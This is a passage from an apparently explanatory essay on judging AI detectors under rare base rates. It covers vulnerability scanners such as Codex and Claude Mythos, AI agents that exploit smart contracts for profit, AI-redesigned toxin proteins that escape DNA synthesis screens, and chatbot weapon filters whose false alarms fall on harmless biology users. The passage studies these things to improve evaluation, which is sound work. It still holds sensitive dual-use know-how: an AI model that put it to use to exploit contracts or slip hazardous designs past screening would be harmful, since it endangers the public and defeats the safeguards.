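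Codex also did most of the labeling, including for its own warnings. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94.36% of them. They checked up to five "true" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project, and Codex never had more than five of either kind on one project. If they followed this rule throughout, they checked every label that Codex gave its own warnings, so its low rate is less likely to come from lenient labeling. But the overall agreement doesn't show whether Codex labeled its own warnings more leniently than those of other tools, and with 22 warnings in each language, the rates are imprecise.

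If the labels are right, Codex raised only two false alarms in about nine million lines of C and C++. If we guess 30 lines per function, that is two in 300,000 functions, a specificity of more than 99.999%. A tool can therefore be as specific as the base-rate argument requires, at least if it reports very little. Codex averaged about two warnings per project, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

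False alarms also tend to come in clusters. On gpac, a multimedia program, CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be null. Of these, 4,827 came from one habit: the programmers skip a check because the functions they call never return a null pointer in normal use. Nobody could have predicted this from another project's false positive rate, and gpac's rate would be far too high for other projects.

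### A crash as a second test

Before sending an alarm to a person, a scanner can try to make the program crash or run a working exploit, and discard the findings that fail. OpenAI says Codex Security does this in an isolated copy of the system where possible. This is the strongest reply to the base-rate argument, because the check acts as a second test whose likelihood ratio multiplies that of the first.

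Suppose the check passes 60% of true findings and 0.1% of false ones. In the earlier example, 54 of the 90 true alarms and about ten of the 9,990 false ones would pass. The predictive value rises from 0.9% to about 84%, but overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 54% because the check discards 36 real flaws.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
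| Detector alone | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Detector, then a check that passes 0.1% of false findings | 54 | 10 | 84% | 54% |
| Detector, then a check that passes 1% of false findings | 54 | 100 | 35% | 54% |

The result depends heavily on how many false findings pass the check. The detector has already wrongly flagged these findings, so the check may err more often on them than on ordinary code. For example, a model might write a test that calls a function with an input no real caller would supply. The crash would be real, but an attacker could not cause it. Clearbluejar's tracing step, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, was also a second test, but the same model performed both steps and could have repeated its mistakes. Rarity still matters after the check. At the 0.009% prevalence of known flaws in C, even the stricter check leaves a predictive value of only 33%.

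A check also changes which kinds of flaws the system finds. A crash is good evidence of a memory error, but the missing permission check in libvirt would let the wrong user change a setting without crashing anything. Suppose 60 of the 90 flagged flaws are memory errors and 30 are permission or logic errors, and that 51 of the first group and three of the second pass the check. The check still passes 60% overall, but it removes 90% of the permission and logic errors, which the overall rate alone would not show.

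### Who pays for a false alarm

A maintainer has to read each report to learn whether it is true. The project-scale researchers spent more than 150 person-hours on 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes each, although that included working out why the false ones were false. At that pace, reviewing the 10,080 alarms in the earlier example would take about 4,300 hours, or 47 hours for each real flaw. Reviewing the 64 findings that passed the stricter check would take 27 hours, or half an hour for each real flaw. Maintainers told OpenAI that their problem was too many poor vulnerability reports rather than a shortage of reports.

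*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports this burden as the average number of findings someone must examine to confirm one known flaw. In the example, that number is 112 before the check and slightly over one after it. The measure is easy to understand, but like precision, it depends on how rare the flaws are, so a figure from a benchmark of vulnerable functions will be too low for a whole program.

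An attacker may hardly notice false alarms. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, had AI agents attack smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The agents worked on simulated copies of the blockchain, and a script counted an attack as successful only if it made a minimum profit, so nobody had to read the failures.

The researchers first tested models on contracts that real attackers had already robbed. Three models together exploited 55.8% of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. The researchers then ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw, and it found a way to exploit two of them (0.07%). The second rate is lower mainly because few of these contracts are likely to have a profitable flaw, but GPT-5 may also have missed some. Only the second test can show whether such attacks pay, because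 the first leaves out the cost of searching contracts that have no flaw. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about their benchmark.

For an attacker who can discard failures automatically, the cost of each success is

cost per exploit = cost per run / (prevalence × sensitivity)

GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 on average, and two of 2,849 succeeded, so each success cost $1,738. The average exploit was worth $1,847, leaving a profit of $109. An estimate based on the benchmark would have been much lower. Even if each known-vulnerable contract had needed 24 runs at $1.22 (eight attempts by each of three models), a success rate of 55.8% would put the cost at about $52 per exploit.

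The profit is very uncertain because it comes from two finds, and with only one the search would have lost money. It also depends heavily on the cost per run. At a tenth of that cost, the same search would have made about $1,670 per exploit, although 99.9% of its runs would still have failed. Predictive value doesn't change with cost, so assessing the risk from attackers also requires measuring the yield per dollar spent.

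The cost of a tool's false alarms depends on how its user checks warnings. On the live projects, Codex cost $2.93 per warning and Claude Code $1.77. For a user who can check warnings automatically at almost no cost, dividing by the share of warnings that were true gives about $4 per real finding for Codex and $8 for Claude Code. If the user had to spend 25 minutes reading each warning, at an assumed $60 an hour, the costs would be about $35 and $125. Claude Code's false alarms add a few dollars per finding in the first case and around $90 in the second.

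Attackers cannot always check a finding so easily, however. Smart contracts are an unusually easy target because anyone can copy the blockchain and test an attack in private. An attacker who lacks a copy of the target has to try each finding on the live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Defenders can run automatic checks on their own software before anyone reads a report. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on whether the person investigating it can test it privately and automatically, as well as on whether they are attacking or defending.

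## Which findings get checked, and by whom

A finding counts as true or false only after someone checks it, and experts can check far fewer findings than an AI system can produce. They also seldom check code in which the system found nothing. Accuracy figures therefore depend on which items the experts chose and what standard they applied. Medical researchers call these problems partial verification, differential verification and an imperfect reference standard.

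Partial verification means that only some items, usually the flagged ones, are checked against the reference standard. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to men with a high PSA, so they learn little about cancer in men with a low one. If a study leaves out everyone without a biopsy, it loses most of the cancers that the test missed and most of the healthy men it correctly cleared, so sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low.

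Differential verification means checking different groups of items against different reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. Of these, 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the investigators relied on follow-up, which could miss a small clot that dissolved by itself. The bias can go in either direction, but in Lijmer's analysis, studies with differential verification made tests look better on average.

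A reference standard is imperfect if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the detector usually looks worse than it is, because some of its correct verdicts count as errors. Shared mistakes make the detector look better, which is a risk when one AI model reviews another's findings, since both may misread the same code in the same way.

### Correcting for partial verification

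Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 functions and flags 100. Experts check 80 of the flagged functions and find a real flaw in 72. They also check 90 of the 900 unflagged functions and find a flaw in one.

| | Functions | Checked | Flawed, among those checked | Flawed, estimated for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 90 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 10 |

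Among the functions that experts checked, the scanner caught 72 of 73 flaws, a sensitivity of 98.6%, and cleared 89 of 97 safe functions, a specificity of 91.8%. But the experts checked 80% of the flagged functions and only 10% of the unflagged ones, so the one missed flaw they found represents about ten missed flaws among all the unflagged functions.

Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies the rates among checked items to the unchecked items in the same group. Let F be the number of flagged items and U the number of unflagged ones. Let a be the flawed share of the checked flagged items, and b the flawed share of the checked unflagged items. Then

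corrected sensitivity = aF / (aF + bU)

corrected specificity = (1 − b)U / ((1 − b)U + (1 − a)F)

In the example, the scanner caught an estimated 90 of 100 flaws and cleared 890 of 900 safe functions, so the corrected sensitivity is 90% and the corrected specificity is 98.9%. Precision is 90% with or without the correction, because it depends only on the flagged items.

The correction assumes that only the scanner's verdict affected an item's chance of being checked, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". If the experts picked the most convincing of the flagged functions to check, the other 20 would contain fewer real flaws than the 90% rate implies. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the statistical literature, found 48 methods of correcting for unchecked items or filling in their status. Some drop the missing-at-random assumption but have to replace it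 with another assumption about the unchecked items.

When the experts find few missed flaws, each one also changes the corrected sensitivity a lot. It would be 100% if they had found none among the 90 unflagged functions, and 82% if they had found two. The 95% confidence interval for one flaw in 90 runs from 0.03% to 6%, so the scanner's sensitivity could be from about 62% to nearly 100%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study of 5,000 people, checking only 10% of them made the estimate of overall accuracy about as imprecise as checking everyone in a study of 100.

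### Anthropic's dashboard

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find and fix flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview. The company also publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
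| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue and decide whether it is real. They judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, which is strong evidence that the models' findings of that kind are rarely false. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The valid share of all candidates would be 15.8% (6,009 of 37,966) if the other 31,590 were all false, and 99.0% if they were all real. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't narrow the range from these data without an assumption about the unreviewed findings.

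Anthropic gives priority to findings of critical or high severity, so the findings it sends for review are not a random sample. As of May 2026, Mythos had rated 27% of its candidates critical or high. The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings, of which Claude had rated 77% critical or high. These are only some of the findings the firms reviewed, but they suggest that the reviewed findings are quite different from the rest.

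How much this matters depends on whether validity varies with severity. Suppose 95% of the findings that Claude rates critical or high are valid, and 80% of the others. In a review where 77% of findings come from the first group, 92% would be valid. Among all the candidates, 27% of which are in that group, 84% would be valid. Anthropic could correct for this by calculating the valid share at each severity level and weighting it by the number of candidates at that level. The correction would still fail if the firms received the more convincing findings within each level.

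The definition of "valid" is also broad. It includes flaws that someone had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is normally unreachable. Counting duplicates as valid is reasonable for judging whether a model recognises real flaws, but it means 6,009 is not a count of separate new vulnerabilities. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic lowered three of its other totals in November, largely because many findings it had reported were duplicates of each other. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm can be wrong, and warns that the count of true positives is only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, but slow to accumulate.

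### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, projected that Mythos was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. Mythos had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying that rate to all the candidates in the group gives

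6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,870

This is the same step as in the Begg and Greenes correction, and it needs the same assumption, that the unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones. Anthropic says its projection is "at our current post-triage true-positive rates", but gives no evidence that those rates apply to the 4,450 unassessed candidates. Without the assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. If reviewers would confirm the unassessed candidates half as often as the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,480.

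The projection also omits the 16,817 candidates that Mythos had rated medium or low, which makes it an underestimate. If 1% of those were in fact serious, they would add about 170.

Claude's severity ratings seem much more accurate on the November dashboard than they did in May. The firms gave exactly the same rating in 88% of the 1,868 comparisons. Of the 1,430 findings Claude had rated critical or high, the firms agreed that 1,373 (96%) belonged in those categories. In May, reviewers had agreed for only 1,094 of the 1,587 valid findings (69%).

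Selection could explain most of that improvement. By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 valid findings that Claude had rated critical or high, but the November comparison contains only 57 such findings. The comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report. Because the company reports serious flaws first, most of the downgraded findings were probably missing. Some may have been dropped as duplicates, and Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the May findings, but those reasons are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400.

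### The same findings under different standards

Maintainers may reject a finding that an outside firm would accept. Mythos scanned the file-transfer program curl in May. The evidence from curl is unusually detailed because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's verdicts.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the report on Mythos's May scan of curl, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that Mythos did not consider vulnerabilities, with "barely any false positives".

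In October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports. The scanner rated one medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe bugs, and one that was completely wrong. The last proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

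| Standard | November scanner, 45 claims | May scan, 5 claims |
|---|---|---|
| A real problem of some kind | 41 (91%) | 2 (40%) |
| A vulnerability, according to curl's maintainers | 5 (11%) | 1 (20%) |
| A vulnerability of medium severity or above | 0 | 0 |

The precision of the November reports is 91% if any real problem counts as a true positive, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. At 11%, a maintainer looking for vulnerabilities reads nine reports for each one found. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

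The 11% is not a correction of the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The 45 reports did not necessarily go through the outside firms, since Anthropic sends some findings directly to maintainers. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so earlier in the year it might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Even so, 80% of the 45 reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

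Maintainers may also reject a report for reasons that have little to do with whether the flaw exists. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) reported that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Many recent reports involve odd combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use, and every accepted vulnerability creates work for curl and everyone who must respond to the advisory. Rejecting such reports is sensible, but it means a project's workload can influence the reference standard. A scanner's measured precision could fall during a busy year even if its findings stayed the same.

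Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. The maintainers' ratings are also a selected sample, because maintainers usually rate a flaw only when they publish an advisory. The gap is still large enough that a count of "serious" flaws needs to specify who rated them.

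Garrity also questions the true positive rate, because the ledger at that time had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is weaker, because a withdrawn finding need not be false. Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Fixes also take time, so a low count reflects delay as well as error.

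*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calls a possible vulnerability reported by a model a "candidate report". It becomes an "accepted vulnerability" once the maintainers or the responsible security team confirm it, and an "exploitable vulnerability" if there is also a credible way to attack it. By these definitions, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate reports in November. Outside firms judged 6,009 of them valid, but many of those were not yet accepted vulnerabilities because maintainers had not ruled on them. "Acknowledged by maintainer" means only that the maintainer responded, not that they confirmed the vulnerability.

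### Why the dashboard cannot give sensitivity

The dashboard, like OpenAI's counts for Codex Security, covers only what a model flagged. Even reviewing all 37,966 candidates would give only a and F in the correction formula, not b, the share of unflagged code that contains a flaw.

Even a tiny value of b can lower sensitivity a lot, because there is so much unflagged code. Suppose the models had found 35,000 real flaws and cleared ten million functions. If one cleared function in 10,000 had a flaw, the models would have missed 1,000 flaws and their sensitivity would be 97%. If one in 1,000 did, they would have missed 10,000 and their sensitivity would be 78%. Someone would have to check thousands of cleared functions to tell these cases apart, and would probably find at most a few flaws.

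Benchmarks label every function, but as with VulSpot, some functions labelled safe may have undiscovered flaws. Suppose 1,000 functions are labelled safe and 20 of them are flawed. A detector that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of safe functions would raise about 28 alarms, 18 of them correct. The benchmark would count all 28 as false, giving a false positive rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

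The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition in which AI systems searched real open-source projects for planted flaws. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (Aggarwal and Singh) reports that systems in the final identified 86% of the planted flaws, and that the winning systems also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted. An automatic scorer that checked findings only against the list of planted flaws would have counted those 18 as false alarms.

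### Waiting for later discoveries

Evaluators can learn about missed flaws by waiting to see what other people find. The Galleri cancer study did this by counting any cancer diagnosed within a year as one the test should have caught. For code, an evaluator could scan one specific version of a program and count the vulnerabilities others later find in it.

The May scan of curl allows a rough attempt. The project received the report on 6 May, a week after releasing version 8.20.0, so the scanned code was probably close to that version. The counts below assume that the vulnerability Mythos found was in that version and is among those listed.

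| Date in 2026 | Known vulnerabilities | Share that the May scan had found |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 12 | 8% |
| June | 18 | 6% |
| After the October release | 46 | 2% |

The late May figure is Stenberg's count of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. The other two come from curl's list of flaws in version 8.20.0 and the project's later vulnerability table. Each estimate of sensitivity is lower than the last, and the true value could be lower still. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one of the 18 flaws fixed in June had been in the code since 2001, so a year without a disclosure is weak evidence that code is safe.

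These figures compare one scan with everything that many people found over the following months, probably with many tools and repeated attempts, so they do not show that Mythos is worse than other tools. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AISLE found six of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in June, more than any other security organisation. AISLE had also scanned curl before.

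Follow-up depends on how hard people look, which changed sharply in 2026. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled that year, and that 70% of credits went to people who had never received one before. The same scanner would therefore tend to look less sensitive after a year of follow-up in 2026 than after a year in 2024. Effort also varies within a year. For example, curl refused vulnerability reports throughout July, so its list of known flaws could hardly grow that month (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*).

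People also search unevenly. Stenberg says that when curl publishes a set of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Follow-up will therefore reveal a larger share of the flaws that resemble known ones than of unfamiliar flaws. Follow-up is also a form of differential verification, because experts examine a flagged function soon after the scan, while an unflagged one counts as safe unless somebody happens to find a flaw in it.

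Follow-up is still useful because it can prove that a scanner missed something. The number of known misses is a minimum for the total, provided that the standard for a vulnerability stays the same. If curl's higher bar leads it to reject flaws that it would have accepted in May, the May scan will seem more sensitive than it was.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, applied it to software. If biologists mark and release 41 frogs from a pond, and six of the 62 frogs in a second catch are marked, they estimate that the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. Geer recommends a slightly different formula that corrects for small samples and gives 377.

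Applied to code, two finders search the same version independently. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second n₂, and m of them are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The second finder caught m of the first finder's n₁ flaws. If it caught the same share of all the other flaws, its sensitivity is m / n₁. By the same reasoning, the first finder's sensitivity is m / n₂, where n₂ is the number of flaws the second finder found. For example, if they find 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, their estimated sensitivities are 40% and 30%, and the program has about 100 flaws. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain.

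The method requires every flaw to be equally easy to find, which is not true of code. Suppose a program has 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and each finder catches 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 45 flaws, and on average they have 32.5 in common. The formula gives a total of about 62, so only about five flaws seem to remain unfound, when more than 42 do. Each finder's sensitivity appears to be 72% instead of 45%. Two AI models with similar training would probably miss even more of the same flaws, which would make the error larger.

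The finders also have to work at the same time. If developers fix the first finder's flaws before the second begins, the overlap will be small or zero, and the estimated total will be enormous. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way around this, in which a review team finds flaws but leaves them in place to see whether the testing team finds them too. The estimate soon stops being useful if developers keep changing the code, because the changes can introduce new flaws.

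Published discoveries rarely meet these conditions. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post from AISLE, reports that the company found all 12 vulnerabilities in an OpenSSL announcement, and that another researcher independently reported one of them 33 days after AISLE did. If we treat that researcher as the second finder, AISLE found the only flaw the second finder reported, so its estimated sensitivity is 100%. But with a single flaw, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 2.5%. The "12 of 12" in the title cannot give sensitivity either, because it leaves out any flaws that nobody found.

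A related method, removal-capture, is meant for flaws that developers fix between searches. If two searches involve equal effort and the second finds fewer flaws, the drop indicates how much of the supply the first used up:

estimated total = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the security company HackerOne, give the example of one team finding 80 flaws and a second finding 60, which implies 320 in total. They then imagine an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which implies 8,000, and conclude that software has probably always been full of flaws. They may be right, but the second example is hypothetical, so it cannot support their conclusion.

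The method does badly on curl's own record. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities and the next fixed nine. From these, the formula gives a total of 36, which would have left only nine to find, but the October release fixed 22. Counting only published flaws that were already present in version 8.20.0, the total is now 46. Search effort was unequal, partly because of the July pause, and the searchers may have had better models by the autumn.

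Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, draws on the theory of computing and finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice. If it is not limited, there is no total to estimate, and sensitivity to "all vulnerabilities" has no clear meaning. An evaluator can partly address this problem by narrowing the question to one version of a program, one list of flaw types and one standard for accepting a finding as a vulnerability. The standard matters because the options in libcurl, the library behind curl, can be combined in an almost endless number of ways. Counting every odd result as a vulnerability would make the total practically unlimited, while counting only flaws that could harm a real application would make it much smaller.

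Within such limits, capture-recapture can still give a useful upper bound on sensitivity. If two finders work separately on the same unfixed code and tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate will usually be too high. An estimate of 30% means the finders are probably missing at least 70% of the flaws, but an estimate of 90% may only mean that they find the same easy ones.

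## Biology: screening tools and capability tests built on known threats

In biology, evaluators use known threats to test the software that screens DNA orders, the filters that stop chatbots from helping with weapons, and the AI models themselves. Only the first two are detectors in the same sense as a vulnerability scanner.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Someone could also order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, so many suppliers check both the customer and the sequence. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, describes the usual procedure. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known sequences and flags it if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", such as part of a regulated pathogen. An employee then reviews the flag and asks the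 customer for an export licence or evidence of a legitimate use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a test for this software with 499 gene fragments linked to disease, all from regulated bacteria and viruses, and 500 fragments from organisms that are not known pathogens. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report that six screening tools flagged 95.2% to 99.8% of the disease-linked fragments and 0% to 3.3% of the others.

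These scores come from clear-cut cases, which is what NIST wanted for a baseline test. The researchers kept a fragment as a positive only if it matched regulated organisms and nothing else in their collection of genomes, which removed most of the ambiguous cases. The tools also search for sequences from the same regulated organisms, so the test mainly shows that a tool can recognise what is already on the lists. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that AI could soon help people design hazardous genes that do not resemble any listed sequence, and no test drawn from the lists can measure how many of those genes a tool would catch.

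The rate of false alarms also depends on which harmless genomes the test includes. The harmless half of the test consists of 50 fragments from each of ten genomes, and one of these, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, has close relatives that are regulated. At least one tool wrongly flagged 17 of the 50 fragments from that strain (34%), compared with 16 of the 450 from the other nine genomes (3.6%). The strain is very common in research, so a supplier could see a higher rate of false alarms than the test did if its customers order many genes from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms.

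Some of the errors were disagreements about labels. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that existing databases have too many inaccurate or ambiguous labels to serve directly as a standard for screening tools. NIST took more care with its labels, but one of its positives came from a gene that many harmless bacteria use in ordinary metabolism. One tool cleared it for that reason, which the test counted as a miss. An older version of one tool misjudged 138 fragments that all six current tools got right. That tool improved after its developers worked with others in the field to harmonise their databases, so today's high scores partly reflect agreement about what to flag.

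### Screening real orders

SecureDNA, one of the six tools, has also screened real orders. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It would have recommended refusing 0.272% of them unless the customer showed proof of authorisation. The researchers manually checked every match to a controlled organism or human virus and judged that 30 of the refusals, or 0.019% of all the sequences, were false alarms. About 93% of the refusals were therefore correct.

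The paper also reports no false alarms on sequences in GenBank, a large public database. This is largely because the system's builders delete any stretch of a controlled sequence that also occurs in an unregulated GenBank entry. All 30 false alarms came from sequences that were not in GenBank, so the false-alarm rate on real orders is more informative.

As with curl, the share of true positives depends on what counts as one. The 93% is the share of refusals that involved a controlled sequence. If a true positive means an order from someone who intends harm, the share is probably close to zero, because the researchers expect the great majority of people who order controlled sequences to be scientists with a good reason. Suppliers need the second check, on the customer, to distinguish these scientists from people who intend harm.

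Baum and colleagues report no false negatives among the controlled sequences in their data. But they describe investigating only the 0.85% of sequences with a relevant match, so this is partial verification. A hazardous sequence unlike anything in the database would have passed uninvestigated. The system correctly refused about 400 sequences. If one in 10,000 of the unmatched sequences had been hazardous, it would have missed about 16, giving a sensitivity of 96%. At one in 1,000, the sensitivity would be about 72%.

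Controlled sequences made up about 0.25% of these orders, compared with half of the NIST test. The table shows the predictive value at each of these proportions, calculated with the error rates from the NIST test.

| Screening tool | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predictive value in the NIST test | Predictive value if 0.25% are controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of the six | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 56% |
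| Most false alarms of the six | 99.8% | 3.3% | 97% | 7% |
| A tool that just meets NIST's pass mark | 95% | 45% | 68% | 0.5% |

The last row follows from Laird and colleagues' proposed pass mark, a sensitivity of at least 95% and an accuracy of at least 75%. When half of the sequences are harmless, a tool can pass while wrongly flagging 45% of the harmless ones. None of the six tools came near that limit. Laird and colleagues put sensitivity first because a missed threat goes to the customer without further checks, but they also warn that too many false alarms could tire reviewers and cause them to miss real threats. Many respondents to the US government's consultation on its screening guidance called the manual review of false positives the greatest cost of screening, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

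### Redesigned proteins

A team from Microsoft, screening companies and DNA suppliers tested positives that were not on any list. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI design software to produce new versions of proteins of concern that had different sequences but might still work. The journal *Science* published the study in 2025, according to the team's summary page, *The Paraphrase Project*. Science News reports about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

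The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, but some did much worse on the redesigned ones, as spectrum bias predicts. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. The developers then updated most of the tools.

Ticong reports that the updated tools flagged 72% of the redesigned proteins on average. Wittmann and colleagues give a mean of 97%, but only for the designs that computer models judged more likely to work like the original. Science News reports that the tools missed about 3% of variants without mentioning that restriction, which makes the tools sound better than the 72% figure does.

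The 97% is the more useful figure if the computer models are right, because a design that does not work is not a true positive and missing it does no harm. But nobody had made the proteins to check. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, later tested redesigned safe proteins in a laboratory and found that a design could have a predicted structure similar to the original without keeping its activity. Some of the "positives" behind the 97% are therefore probably harmless. They also concluded that the design software of the time could not reliably produce proteins that both kept working and escaped detection. This suggests the tools' sensitivity to working designs was not much worse than 97%, but the evidence comes from safe proteins and the software of 2025.

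The developers also updated their tools during the project, so the final figure applies to the kind of redesign that prompted the updates. A new design method could produce a different spectrum of cases. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on fragments of the redesigned proteins, included only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged, so its detection rates apply to the easier cases.

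### Filters for chatbot misuse

AI companies run filters, usually called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. To measure how well a filter works, a company needs harmful requests to test it on, but it has few confirmed ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers addressed this by writing a "constitution" that defines harmful content, in this case about chemical weapons, and having a language model generate examples from it. They found that a second constitution, with categories of harmless content, could make the filter much more accurate.

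A detection rate measured on such examples shows how well the filter recognises requests that fit the definition. Someone planning an attack might ask questions that sound like coursework, or might not know enough to ask directly for what they need. Generated examples may include too few requests like these, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

False alarms are easier to measure because Anthropic has plenty of ordinary traffic. Its filter increased refusals on that traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If almost none of those users were seeking a weapon, nearly all of the extra refusals were false alarms.

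Nobody knows the true rate of misuse, so any predictive value depends on an assumed rate. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, one in 100,000 of them is a real attempt at misuse, and a filter with this false alarm rate catches 95% of the attempts.

| | Balanced test | A day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,500 | 95 |
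| Harmless requests blocked | 38 | 38,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 99.6% | 0.25% |

In real use, the filter would block 400 harmless requests for each harmful one it blocked. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, it could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000. If misuse were ten times rarer, the filter's predictive value would drop from about 0.25% to 0.025%.

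Whether it is acceptable for only 0.25% of alarms to be real depends on what the company does with an alarm. If it refuses to answer, a harmless user loses one reply, and a company might accept about 400 such refusals to stop one attempt at a weapon. If it closed an account or called the police after every alarm, it would do so to about 400 harmless users for each real attempt it caught. An alarm could still be worth a closer look, since it raises the probability of misuse 250-fold, from 0.001% to 0.25%.

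An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Most chatbot requests have nothing to do with weapons, so they are easy controls. If 2% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filter would refuse 19% of those requests, enough for a working biologist to notice at once.

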